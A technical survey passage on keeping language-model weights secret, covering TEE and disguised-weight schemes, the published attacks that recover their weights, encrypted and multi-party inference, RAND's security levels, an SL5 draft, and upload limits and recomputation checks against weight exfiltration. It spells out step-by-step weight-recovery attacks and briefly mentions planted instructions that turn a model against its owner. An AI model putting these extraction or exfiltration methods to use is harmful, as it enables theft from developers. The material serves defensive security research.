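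Some designs fit a model into a small TEE by protecting only part of it. DarkneTZ (2020) runs the last layers inside the TEE and the rest outside, while others protect the first or middle layers. The device's owner gets exact copies of the unprotected layers and has to replace only the protected ones.

NNSplitter (2023) hides much less. It changes 0.002% of the weights, chosen for their importance, and keeps the corrections in the TEE. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes how an attacker can find the changed weights. A trained model's weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size, and the altered ones show up as clusters. The attacker then retrains only those weights.

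### Computing on disguised weights

The other approach disguises all the large matrices and puts them on the GPU, while the TEE keeps the information needed to correct the results.

Suppose a layer's secret matrix W has the columns (2, 0) and (1, 3). For the input x = (1, 2), the correct output x · W is (2, 7). To disguise W, the TEE multiplies the first column by 3 and the second by 2, then swaps them. The GPU receives W′, whose columns are (2, 6) and (6, 0). The TEE also adds a random mask, m = (4, 1), to the input and sends the GPU (5, 3). The calculation then runs as follows:

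1. The GPU multiplies (5, 3) by W′ and returns (28, 30).
2. The TEE subtracts the effect of the mask, m · W′ = (14, 24), which leaves (14, 6).
3. The TEE swaps the two numbers back and divides them by 3 and 2, which gives (2, 7).

The mask is needed even though users know what they typed, because the TEE also shuffles the values that pass between layers. If it sent them out unmasked, the device's owner could compare the values before and after the shuffle and work out the secret order.

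Real designs calculate modulo a large prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. A fresh random mask then makes every possible result equally likely, so it hides the input completely. This protection depends on using each mask only once. If the TEE used (4, 1) again for the input (3, 1), it would send (7, 2). Subtracting the first masked input from the second gives (2, −1), which is the difference between the two real inputs. An attacker who could make one input zero would see the mask.

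Among the early designs, Slalom (2019) masked the inputs and checked the GPU's results but did not hide the weights. SOTER (2022) multiplied each protected operation by a secret number, and ShadowNet (2023) transformed the weights of the linear layers. Zheng and colleagues attacked SOTER and ShadowNet on image networks, using the disguised weights to help copy each model. These copies were 2.25 times as accurate as copies made from the model's answers alone for SOTER, and 1.95 times as accurate for ShadowNet. The ratio for an unprotected model was 2.6, so neither disguise helped much.

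### The February 2026 attack on precomputed masks

Removing the mask in step 2 is slow because the TEE has to calculate m · W′ for each fresh mask, which is the same large multiplication that it sent to the GPU. One shortcut is to prepare a few masks and their products with W′ when the program starts, then mix them in random proportions for each request. With ten prepared masks, the memory needed for each LLaMA-3 8B layer falls from about 224 MB to 0.7 MB, and the time from 70 milliseconds to 0.23.

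Saini and colleagues showed that this shortcut lets an attacker recover the secret order. Suppose there is only one prepared mask, so every mask is a multiple of it. The attacker can replace the values that enter the TEE. They send (0, 0, 0) and get back (2, 4, 6), so every shuffled mask must be a multiple of (1, 2, 3). They then send (1, 0, 0) and get back (3, 7, 9). Subtracting 3 × (1, 2, 3) leaves (0, 1, 0), so the TEE moves the first value to the second position. Repeating this for the other positions reveals the whole order.

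With ten prepared masks, the attacker needs at least ten zero inputs to learn every direction a mask can take, then one more request for each position. For LLaMA-3 8B, this took 14,346 requests and about 6.2 minutes per layer. At that rate, all 32 layers would take about 3.3 hours. One layer of LLaMA-3.1 405B took about 101 minutes.

The copied 8B model scored 82.34% on a test of school mathematics, the same as the original. It produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version that paying customers use.

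The researchers tested a simulation of TransLinkGuard, a 2024 design for language models, rather than a commercial product. The attack applies only if the TEE reuses prepared masks, but using fresh masks was very slow. In one test with a 128-token prompt, the first token of the answer took 187 seconds with fresh masks and 3.6 seconds with prepared ones.

Preparing more masks doesn't fix the problem. The attack time grows only in proportion to the number of masks, and a 128 MB TEE has room for at most about 56 per layer with LLaMA-3 8B. Choosing a random subset of the masks for each request also failed, because the attacker could still learn all the directions by collecting more samples.

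The same weakness affects a defence against tampering. SOTER and a later design, TSQP, mix test inputs with known answers into the GPU's work so that the TEE can detect false results. Both build these tests from a small fixed set, ten in SOTER's case. In simulations, Saini and colleagues identified the tests by looking for the pattern common to separate batches of traffic. An attacker could then answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else.

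### How a public base model helps the attacker

Many companies build their models by fine-tuning an open one, which usually changes the weights only slightly. An attacker can download the open model and use its weights as an approximation of the secret ones.

In the earlier example, suppose the open model's columns are (2.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 3.1). The GPU holds the disguised columns (2, 6) and (6, 0). Multiplying a column by a positive number changes its length but not its direction, so (6, 0) still points almost the same way as (2.1, 0.1), and (2, 6) almost the same way as (0.9, 3.1). The attacker can therefore match the columns and undo the swap.

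*Game of Arrows*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, used this method against five widely used disguises. The paper also proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions too. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, give its formula for each column w as

w′ = p · w + q · v

Here p and q are secret numbers that differ between columns, and v is a secret direction that all the columns in a layer share. ArrowCloak then shuffles the columns. Because the columns share v, the TEE needs only one extra product, x · v, to correct the whole output.

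In August 2026, Liu and colleagues used that shared direction to break ArrowCloak. Suppose the secret columns are (2, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 2), and v is (0, 0, 1). With p = 3 and q = 40, the first column becomes (6, 0, 43). With p = 2 and q = 90, the second becomes (2, 6, 94). The third number varies far more than the others, which reveals the direction of the mask. An attacker can ignore the third number and match (6, 0) and (2, 6) to the open model as before.

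In a real layer, v can point in any direction, and the attacker finds it with the singular value decomposition, the same tool used to find hidden dimensions from logits. After removing that direction and matching the columns, the attacker estimates p and the amount of mask in each column, then reverses the formula. The recovered weights keep most of the fine-tuning changes because the attacker calculates them from the disguised weights and uses the open model only for the estimates.

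| Model and task | Columns matched correctly | Original's score | Copy's score | Agreement between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, classifying images | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, judging sentiment | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, judging sentiment | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining polyps in medical images | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

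The scores measure accuracy, except in the last row, where they measure overlap with the correct outline. The attack took 11.5 seconds on BERT-base and needed no queries to the secret model. It also matched every column in two fine-tuned image generators, though the copies' pictures differed from the originals' in small details. All these models are small by current standards, but the researchers predict from their analysis that the shared direction is easier to find in wider matrices, so a larger model should not be safer.

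The attack fails without the right open model. When Liu and colleagues used a separately trained GPT-2 as the reference, they matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy's accuracy fell to 51.8%, close to chance for two categories. They could also identify the correct reference by how well its columns matched, so an attacker can try several. A developer could avoid this attack by training from scratch, at much greater cost, but the attack on precomputed masks would still work because it needs no public model.

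ArrowCloak could use several shared directions instead of one. With 64 directions, the copy of BERT-base still agreed with the original on 95.5% of inputs. Agreement fell to 74.4% with 256 directions and 48.1% with 512. But by the researchers' count, correcting the output for 256 directions takes half as much arithmetic as doing all the protected multiplications inside the TEE, and correcting it for 512 takes just as much, which leaves no reason to use the GPU.

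ArrowCloak was broken about a year after publication, and an app can stay on customers' phones for much longer than that. A developer should therefore assume that customers will eventually recover weights disguised this way, and should keep any model that must stay secret on servers it controls.

### What the security proofs assume

ArrowCloak's designers had argued that undoing the disguise was as hard as learning with errors (LWE), a problem that underlies much modern cryptography. Solving LWE means finding secret numbers from many linear equations that contain small random errors, using arithmetic modulo a fixed number. To prove their claim, the designers needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Instead, they rewrote ArrowCloak's equation as an LWE problem. That would show at most that solving LWE is one way to break ArrowCloak, and there may be easier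 ways.

LWE also requires random coefficients and independent errors, but ArrowCloak derives both from the secret weights. Its designers checked only that the errors had roughly the right spread and shape. In Liu and colleagues' tests, all 73 protected layers of BERT-base passed those checks, but the attack still matched every column.

Amulet, which Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, present as provably secure, uses a stronger disguise. It replaces a weight matrix W with

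W′ = Q⁻¹ · W · S

where Q and S are secret random matrices. This mixes all the columns together, so an attacker can't compare them one by one. Each layer's output carries a disguise that the next layer's weights expect, and the GPU can also carry out the non-linear steps on disguised values. The TEE therefore handles only the model's input and final output. It uses new input masks for every request but can prepare them while the device is idle.

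On a laptop with an RTX 2070 Super GPU, models protected with Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as unprotected ones. For GPT-2 XL, the largest language model tested, the figure was about 2.9. Some disguised models also needed much more storage. ResNet-50, for example, grew from 90 to 266 MB. Preparing new masks took 0.72 seconds per request for the smallest GPT-2. The tests covered classification, which needs one pass through the model. A chatbot needs a pass for every token, so preparing the masks could become the main delay.

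Amulet's disguised weights reveal some information about the real ones, although Mao and colleagues claim to prove that they reveal none. They argue that for any candidate W, some choice of Q and S would produce the W′ that the attacker sees. But to reveal nothing, W′ would also have to be equally likely for every candidate, and it isn't, because Amulet draws the entries of its random matrices from between −1 and 1. With a single weight w, for example, the disguised value is w · s / q. A value near 50 is ten times as likely if w is 10 as it is if w is 1, because a smaller weight needs a more extreme ratio of s to q.

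The proof also treats each layer separately and assumes that combining layers reveals nothing more. Amulet's own formulas for attention contradict this. It disguises two of the matrices in an attention block, Wᵥ and Wₒ, as N⁻¹ · Wᵥ · S and S⁻¹ · Wₒ · N. An attacker who multiplies the disguised matrices gets

N⁻¹ · Wᵥ · S · S⁻¹ · Wₒ · N = N⁻¹ · (Wᵥ · Wₒ) · N

S cancels out, and the remaining disguise doesn't change the sum of the product's diagonal entries, so the attacker learns exactly what that sum is for the secret matrices. This is far from recovering the weights, but it could help identify the open model that the secret one came from. The proof also assumes that the TEE leaks nothing, and it doesn't cover copying a model by training on its answers.

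There is less evidence that MirageNet is secure. It protects only convolutional networks, whose weights form small grids called kernels. It subtracts a mixture of random kernels from each real one, adds decoys and shuffles the order. Zheng and colleagues report that it ran at 71% of the speed of their baseline, compared with 56% for an earlier design called GroupCover. In their tests, an attacker who used the disguised weights made copies only 0.56 times as accurate as those made from the model's answers alone. An attacker can always ignore the disguised weights, so this result shows that the decoys hindered one method of attack, not that MirageNet is safer than a model behind an API.

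MirageNet's published procedure also repeats the mistakes that broke earlier designs. It subtracts the same mixture from every kernel in a layer, which leaves the differences between kernels unchanged. If two real weights are 5 and 8 and the mixture is 3, the disguised weights are 2 and 5, which differ by the same amount as the real ones. An attacker still has to separate the real kernels from the decoys and undo the shuffling, but can compare these differences with those in an open model. The instructions for masking inputs are also inconsistent. The TEE draws a new mask for each input but subtracts the precomputed effect of a single fixed mask. The result is correct only if the two masks match, and using the fixed mask every time would reveal the differences between inputs.

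## Proofs and benchmarks of computing on encrypted data

Disguised weights failed because they kept traces of the real ones, and their security proofs covered too little. Two older cryptographic methods have stronger proofs. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, and secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result without revealing their inputs to each other. Neither needs trusted hardware, but both are slow.

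### Calculating on a ciphertext

A toy version of homomorphic encryption works on the numbers 0 to 16. The client's secret key is 1,001. To encrypt 3, the client adds a random multiple of 17 and a random multiple of 1,001, say 34 and 7,007, and sends 7,044. The server multiplies this by its weight, 5, and returns 35,220. The client takes the remainder after dividing by 1,001, which is 185, and then the remainder after dividing that by 17, which is 15. The server has computed 3 × 5 without receiving the 3 unencrypted.

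If the server also multiplied by 6, the first remainder should be 1,110, which is larger than the key, so decryption would give 7 instead of the correct 5. Real schemes use far larger numbers, but their added randomness also grows with each multiplication, so a server can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row before it needs bootstrapping, a slow operation that refreshes the ciphertext.

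Most systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into each ciphertext and gives slightly approximate results.

### Multiplying secret shares

In MPC, the parties split each secret number into random-looking shares. To split 3 modulo 17, the client can choose 8 and 12, which add up to 20, and subtracting 17 leaves 3. The client keeps the 8 and gives the server the 12. The server learns nothing about the secret number, because 12 could be a share of any number from 0 to 16.

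To multiply the secret by a weight of 5, each party multiplies its own share. The client gets 40, which is 6 modulo 17, and the server gets 60, which is 9. The results add up to 15.

This works only if both parties know the weight. If the weight must stay secret, the parties have to split it too. The product then includes terms that neither party can calculate alone, because each term combines the client's share of one number with the server's share of the other.

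The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. The parties receive shares of all three in advance, and neither knows the numbers themselves. For an input x and a weight w, they reveal only x − a and w − b, then use

x · w = c + (x − a) · b + (w − b) · a + (x − a) · (w − b)

With x = 3, w = 5, a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2, the revealed differences are 2 and 3, and the sum is 2 + 4 + 3 + 6 = 15. On the right-hand side, each party only multiplies its shares by revealed numbers, which it can do alone. The parties need a new triple for every multiplication, for the same reason that a TEE needs a new mask for every input.

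### Who learns what

*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. The provider knows its weights, so it can multiply the client's encrypted data by them directly. For the steps between matrix multiplications, the two parties switch to shares. For example, if the provider holds an encrypted 15, it adds a random 9 and sends the result to the client, which decrypts it as 7 (24 modulo 17). The provider keeps −9, or 8 modulo 17, as its share. Without the random number, the client would see the values inside the network and could use them to work out the weights.

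Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, a related system for long documents, define exactly what each party may learn. The usual two-party guarantee looks like this:

| Information | Client | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Input and answer | Sees both | Learns neither |
| Weights | Learns only what the answer implies | Holds them unencrypted |
| Architecture, input length, message sizes | Knows them | Knows them |

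Both systems treat the architecture as public, so neither protects an owner who wants to hide it. EncFormer also treats the learned scale and shift values in the normalisation steps as public. In BERT-base, an older model for classifying text, this reveals about 37,000 of roughly 110 million parameters.

The ciphertexts themselves can also leak weights. In the toy scheme, the client sent 7,044 and received 35,220, so it can divide the second number by the first to learn that the weight is 5. To prevent this, the server must add fresh random multiples of 17 and 1,001 before it replies. EncFormer's security argument for the switch to shares concerns the number that the client decrypts, so anyone building such a system should check separately that the server adds this randomness to the ciphertext.

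The method therefore protects the weights from users but not from an intruder on the provider's server, who can copy the unencrypted file. To stop that intruder, the owner could split the weights into shares held on servers run by different organisations. This fails if the organisations combine their shares or if one administrator can access all the servers. Alternatively, the owner could encrypt the weights as well, but this makes computation slower. In EncFormer's measurements, multiplying two encrypted vectors took 2.65 milliseconds, while multiplying an encrypted vector by an unencrypted one took 0.36 milliseconds.

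### Clients that break the protocol

These guarantees assume semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. They found that 55 assume semi-honest parties and only four protect against malicious parties, who may send anything. The assumption was unclear in the other three.

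EncFormer's and FESC's proofs don't cover a client that breaks the protocol, but someone trying to steal a model has no reason to follow it. If nobody checked its messages, such a client could learn the secret matrix W used in the final multiplication, column by column. Before that multiplication, the client encrypts its share of the hidden vector and the server adds its own share. In the toy model from the proofs about logits, the hidden vector (2, 1) gave the logits (2, 1, 3, 1). If the client adds 1 to its share of the first number, the server calculates with (3, 1) and returns (3, 1, 4, 2). The difference between the two results, (1, 0, 1, 1), is the first column of W. Changing the second number in another run gives the second column.

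For a model with the dimensions of gpt-oss-120b, one honest run and 2,880 altered ones would reveal all 579 million entries of W if the client receives every logit. The 2024 attacks on OpenAI's models could recover W only up to an unknown h × h matrix, because an ordinary user can't choose the changes to the hidden vector. The non-linear steps would again make earlier layers harder to recover, but the client, unlike an ordinary user, could make its change immediately before the layer it wanted to study.

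Protocols that guard against malicious parties can prevent this by attaching a tag to each shared value, such as the value multiplied by a secret number k that neither party knows. A client that adds 1 to its share would also have to add k to the tag, which it can only guess, and a wrong guess stops the run. The tags require extra computation and communication. Mosformer (2025) and SMASH (2026), both among the systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, aim for this stronger security.

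Systems that use only homomorphic encryption give the client less opportunity to interfere, because it sends one encrypted input and receives one encrypted result.

### Why softmax is expensive

A matrix multiplication needs only additions and multiplications. Softmax also needs exponentials and a division, and ReLU depends on whether a number is negative. When a number is split into secret shares between two parties, neither can tell its sign from its own share, so they have to exchange several messages to determine it without revealing the number. Systems that use homomorphic encryption usually replace such functions with polynomials, which need several multiplications in a row and so use up the ciphertext's limited capacity for multiplication faster.

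Das and colleagues explain that matrix operations take most of the computing time in ordinary inference, but under encryption the non-linear steps account for most of the messages, the data exchanged and the length of the chains of multiplications.

EncFormer reduces this overhead by changing the model. It replaces the exponential in softmax with (x + c)⁵ and divides by a fixed number instead of the sum. The fifth power takes three multiplications: squaring x + c, squaring the result, and multiplying by x + c. The normalisation steps also use a fixed divisor, so they need no messages.

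The owner has to retrain the model to work with these substitutes. On a sentiment test, BERT-base scored 91.78% in EncFormer and 92.43% in its standard form. On a smaller test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 70.03% in EncFormer and 72.56% in its standard form.

Multiplying large matrices can still take most of the time in encrypted inference. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, first adapted an earlier design called THOR to Llama 3 8B. Matrix multiplications took 75.6% of the time in one layer, and non-linear functions took 9%. The slowest single step was converting the weights into the format that CKKS needs. Their own system, Themis, reuses the converted weights, but matrix multiplications still took about half of the time for a layer.

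### Benchmarks from 2023 to 2026

PUMA, a 2023 system in which three parties compute together, needed roughly five minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B. Das and colleagues use a lower figure from its results, 164 seconds for the second token, which excludes prompt processing. The parties exchanged 2.1 GB for that token over a local network running at 20 gigabits per second.

EncFormer, published in April 2026, needs only two parties, but its tests used much smaller models. These are the times in minutes for one pass through each model, with one A100 GPU and four kinds of network:

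| Model and input | 1 Gbps, 0.3 ms delay | 400 Mbps, 4 ms | 100 Mbps, 4 ms | 100 Mbps, 80 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base, 64 tokens | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| BERT-large, 128 tokens | 5.3 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 20.6 |

The researchers measured the computing time and calculated the network time from the number of messages and bytes. For BERT-base, raising the delay (the time for a message and its reply) from 4 to 80 milliseconds adds 4.3 minutes, which implies about 3,400 exchanges. EncFormer counts only seven rounds of messages per layer for the non-linear functions, or 84 for the whole model. Switches between ciphertexts and shares, and smaller exchanges within each round, probably account for most of the difference.

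The same GPU runs BERT-base in 4.5 milliseconds without encryption, so EncFormer is about 30,000 times slower. In the earlier benchmarks, TEEs reduced throughput by at most about 39%.

Fan and colleagues published their results for Themis in September 2026. Themis took 366.4 seconds to process 128 encrypted tokens through all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B on one H100 GPU, using 58.9 GiB of its memory. The client takes no part in this calculation, so there are no network delays during it. The 366.4 seconds exclude the client's own work, including looking up the vector for each token.

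Themis protects only the user's text. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public, and the client needs a copy of the token vectors to prepare its input. The result is therefore evidence about the speed of encrypted inference, but not about whether a model of that size can be kept secret.

The evidence on Themis's accuracy is also incomplete. Replacing the non-linear functions with polynomials raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 12.67 to 12.79. That test ran without encryption, and the paper has only a placeholder for the encrypted result. In a separate test, three encrypted runs on one 128-token input all produced the expected next token.

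Longer inputs are a particular problem because attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the attention computation. FESC avoids this by using Mamba, a type of model without attention. A 12-layer version processed 2,048 tokens in 77.3 minutes on one A100 GPU and in 36.0 minutes on four.

Das and colleagues found that, under conventional cryptographic protection, the largest model had stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024. They extrapolated from published results to estimate the time per token for larger models:

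| Method | 7 to 13 billion parameters | 70 billion, projected | 405 billion, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two parties and a helper, excluding preparation | 23–38 s | 115 s | 384 s |
| PUMA: three parties | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 h |
| BumbleBee: two parties, both methods combined | 832 s | 2.3 h | 13 h |
| NEXUS: homomorphic encryption, one request | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

SIGMA looks fastest partly because its time excludes the delivery of single-use keys from the helper. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the keys for each request would total about 1.4 TB and take about 20 minutes to send at 9.4 Gbps. NEXUS can process 32 requests together, which reduces its average time for a model of that size to 7.6 minutes per request.

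When the researchers fitted their formula to SIGMA's smaller models, it predicted the time for the 13-billion-parameter model to within 7.7%. A projection to 405 billion parameters is much less certain, because that is 31 times the size of the largest model measured. But even a tenfold error would leave all four methods far too slow for a chatbot.

### Which speed-ups can be compared

New systems usually claim to be several times faster than older ones, but often under different conditions. In their October 2026 study, Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 possible pairs among their 62 systems. To count as directly comparable, two results had to match in eight respects:

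- what the system protects, and from whom (two separate conditions);
- the kind of model and how far the researchers had altered it (also two);
- which costs the time includes, and whether it is an average over many requests (two more);
- the network;
- whether the papers reported enough detail.

Only one pair, Euston and NEXUS, passed, because Euston's developers had rebuilt NEXUS for their comparison. Even these two papers differ on whether the client's preparation time should count. When Das and colleagues gave papers the benefit of the doubt wherever information was missing, 93 pairs were comparable, still under 5%.

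They also concluded that no headline speed-up came from a better protocol alone, though better protocols contributed in 49 of the 62 papers. This conclusion depends more on judgement. When a language model independently classified the main reason for each paper's gain, its answer matched the researchers' for only 37 of the 62.

The claim that EncFormer is 9.8 times as fast as BOLT, an earlier system, does not meet the eight conditions because BOLT's times come from BOLT's own paper. Zhu and colleagues also compared EncFormer with THOR and Powerformer, which use only homomorphic encryption, using the same encryption software and the same substitutes for the non-linear functions. On a local network, EncFormer was 3.5 times as fast as THOR and 1.9 times as fast as Powerformer. These smaller figures are better evidence of how much the design itself contributes.

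Themis appeared too late for the October study's collection. Fan and colleagues report that it is 4.51 times as fast as their adaptation of THOR on the same GPU, with the same model and encryption settings. That is a fair test of the two programs, but THOR was designed for BERT and assumed that the weights were already in the right format. Themis was 7.8 times as fast at multiplying by the weights in one layer, but only about 2.6 times as fast excluding the time both systems spent converting the weights. An operator with enough storage to convert the weights in advance might therefore gain much less from switching to Themis.

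### What the answer still reveals

Even a perfect protocol must give the client the model's answer, and its proof shows only that the client learns nothing more. The client can still calculate part of the last layer from logits or train a copy on the answers. Zhou and colleagues point out that studies of cryptographic inference assume a curious provider, whereas studies of model theft assume a malicious user. A proof about cryptographic inference therefore gives little assurance against model theft by users.

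Encryption can make these attacks easier. To return only the next token, the provider would have to choose it from tens or hundreds of thousands of encrypted logits, which requires many slow comparisons. If the client chooses the token instead, it receives every logit, whereas OpenAI's interface offers only the top 20 log-probabilities.

For now, the slow speed provides some protection. To find the hidden dimension of a secret model the size of Llama 3 8B, a client would need logits from slightly more than 4,096 positions in its text. Collecting them at Themis's speed would take about 17 days if each run returned logits for one position, but about three and a half hours if each run returned them for all 128.

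The provider also loses defences that depend on reading the prompts or answers, such as filtering out memorised text and recognising the repeated prompts of a distillation campaign. It can still see who is paying, how many requests they send and how long their inputs are, so it would have to rely on account checks and usage limits.

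## Threat models and standards for restricted facilities

Computing on encrypted data is still far too slow for a chatbot, so an intruder or insider with access to the inference server may be able to copy a commercial model's weights. Developers therefore also need to restrict who can reach the server and how much data can leave it.

### How RAND ranked attacks and attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out a scale of attackers and defences. Its researchers interviewed 32 people (the conclusion gives the number as 31), including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies, six government security specialists and six experts from the security industry.

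The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from stolen passwords and software flaws to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. The list also includes model extraction and distillation. An attack qualified if someone had used it successfully against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for cases that are not public.

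The experts then scored each attack from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker. Each score is an estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. Attackers who try many times can do better than their score suggests.

RAND used the scores to decide which defences a company needs against each class. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for at least one of the two strongest. A company that plans only for criminals may therefore not have considered these eight.

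The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about side channels, physical access and what the most capable states can do. RAND argues that the public record understates state attacks because most stay hidden for years or forever. That is plausible, but it also means outsiders can't check the scores for the strongest attackers.

### The five security levels

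Each of RAND's security levels (SL1 to SL5) describes the protection needed against one class of attacker. Each level includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions for servers that run the model |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs; regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers; managed encryption keys; guarded data centres; monitoring of copies |
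| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted interface to the weights; approval by several people; limits on queries per account |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output; special hardware for outside connections; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated network for weights not in production use; constant response times; supervision of everyone who enters |

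RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Layers are independent only if one can fail without the others failing, so two locks that open with the same administrator's password count as one layer.

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 unachievable with existing technology. It said that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and called for research into how to serve customers at SL5. Its experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

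In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, shorter guidance for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. It recommends storing weights in a separate enclave or a hardware security module, hardening the interfaces for accessing them, and disabling hardware connections that the system doesn't need. Unlike RAND, the agencies do not match their measures to classes of attacker, so their guidance is less useful for deciding how much protection is enough.

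### What each restriction prevents

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into specific requirements. They wrote this first draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare for, such as new buildings and chips. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

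Under the draft, training, research and internal use of the model take place on a network with no connection to the outside world, so an attacker who steals an employee's password can't log in remotely. Inside that network, "Weight Enclaves" hold only the systems that need direct access to the weights, so an attacker who takes over a researcher's computer elsewhere on the network can't read the weights.

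Authorised staff with ordinary access to the weights file can copy it. A narrow interface, in which they work through a restricted program, lets them run or fine-tune the model without receiving the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a company must restrict access to a few dozen people at most, but the number matters less if the interface prevents copying.

Two-person approval protects against one employee who takes a bribe, gives in to threats or loses a password. The system can enforce this rule by splitting a decryption key so that neither person's part works alone. The draft requires two authorised people for operations on the weights and in the rooms that house the machines. Two people who conspire can still defeat it. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

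Any program inside an enclave could contain a malicious component that sends the weights out. The draft therefore allows only tested and digitally signed code there, and bans interactive programming. Individually harmless programs can still leak data in combination. For instance, one approved program might copy part of the weights into shared memory, and another might write that memory to a log. According to the draft, current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

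Physical controls deal with intruders and with signals that leave the building. The draft requires walls without gaps, double-door entrances that stop people from following someone else in, and a ban on wireless devices. Shielding and filtered power supplies block radio signals like those researchers picked up a metre from a graphics card in the Kraken experiment. The chips themselves need protection against tampering, which RAND also expects but manufacturers currently exclude from their guarantees.

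Data entering the facility can also be dangerous, because a document could contain instructions that make the model act against its owner. The draft requires staff to hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening. But according to the draft, no existing screening method is good enough against sophisticated attackers.

### How long the weights take to leave

Every useful facility has to send some data out, and a thief can try to use the same route. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) points out that weights are much larger than most other files that need protecting. A cap on outgoing data can therefore delay a theft that nobody has noticed.

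The minimum time needed to copy a model's parameters out of a facility is the size of the file divided by the daily limit on outgoing data. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte, which can be sent out in one day if the limit is a terabyte a day, but takes 200 days if the limit is 5 gigabytes. The SL5 draft calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that an attacker who controls all the server's software still can't raise it.

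The limit on outgoing data can't be lower than the amount legitimate users need. The post *text compression can help secure model weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. By these rough figures, an attacker who used the whole allowance could steal the model in a day, but customers would stop getting answers and the provider would notice. To stay hidden, the attacker has to use a small part of the allowance and take longer.

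RAND's experts disagreed more heatedly about these limits on outgoing data than about most measures. Some called them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and would harm legitimate use. Each view can be right for some services. A very large model that writes short research results for its own developer needs to send out little data, but a small model with millions of customers may send out more text in an hour than its weights take up. The SL5 draft states that its own limit works only if the weights are much larger than the model's outputs.

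### Recomputing answers to limit what they can hide

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design meant to reduce how much stolen data can leave inside ordinary answers. A separate server recomputes a random sample of the answers and compares the results with what customers received.

They define the problem as a game:

1. An attacker who controls the inference server receives a random string of bits, which stands for the weights.
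2. The attacker writes an answer to a prompt.
3. A checker accepts the answer or flags it.
4. If the checker accepts it, the attacker's partner outside tries to reconstruct the whole string from the answer.

Suppose the checker would accept only 1,024 different answers to the prompt. The attacker's choice of answer can then convey at most 10 bits. A 20-bit secret string has 1,048,576 possible values, so the partner will recover it in at most about one game in 1,000. This limit holds for every method of hiding data, because it depends only on how many answers the checker accepts.

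Recomputation keeps that number small. A model chooses its words using random numbers that the computer derives from a starting value called a seed, so the same model, prompt and seed should give the same answer every time. In practice, computers round their results, so adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Rinberg and colleagues found that this left the next token uncertain at only about 2% of positions.

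For a model with gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, each freely chosen token can carry 17.6 bits, so an unchecked 500-token answer could carry up to 8,800 bits. If checking by recomputation allows only one option for 490 of the tokens and two for each of the other ten, the answer can carry only 10 bits.

The researchers tested open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that the check limited hidden data to under 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. At one terabyte of traffic a day, that limit allows less than 5 gigabytes of hidden data, so they estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days. The paper gives two false-alarm rates for this result, 1% in the abstract (10,000 false alarms per million honest tokens) and 0.01% in the introduction (100 per million).

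Checking takes less computing than generating, because the model can process a finished answer in one pass. But the guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The checking server is honest, and nobody has tampered with its software.
- A secure log records every prompt, answer and seed.
- The attacker can't predict or influence which answers the server will check.
- No data leaves through side channels or on stolen hardware.

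The checking server also needs its own copy of the weights, which the owner has to protect as carefully as the first.

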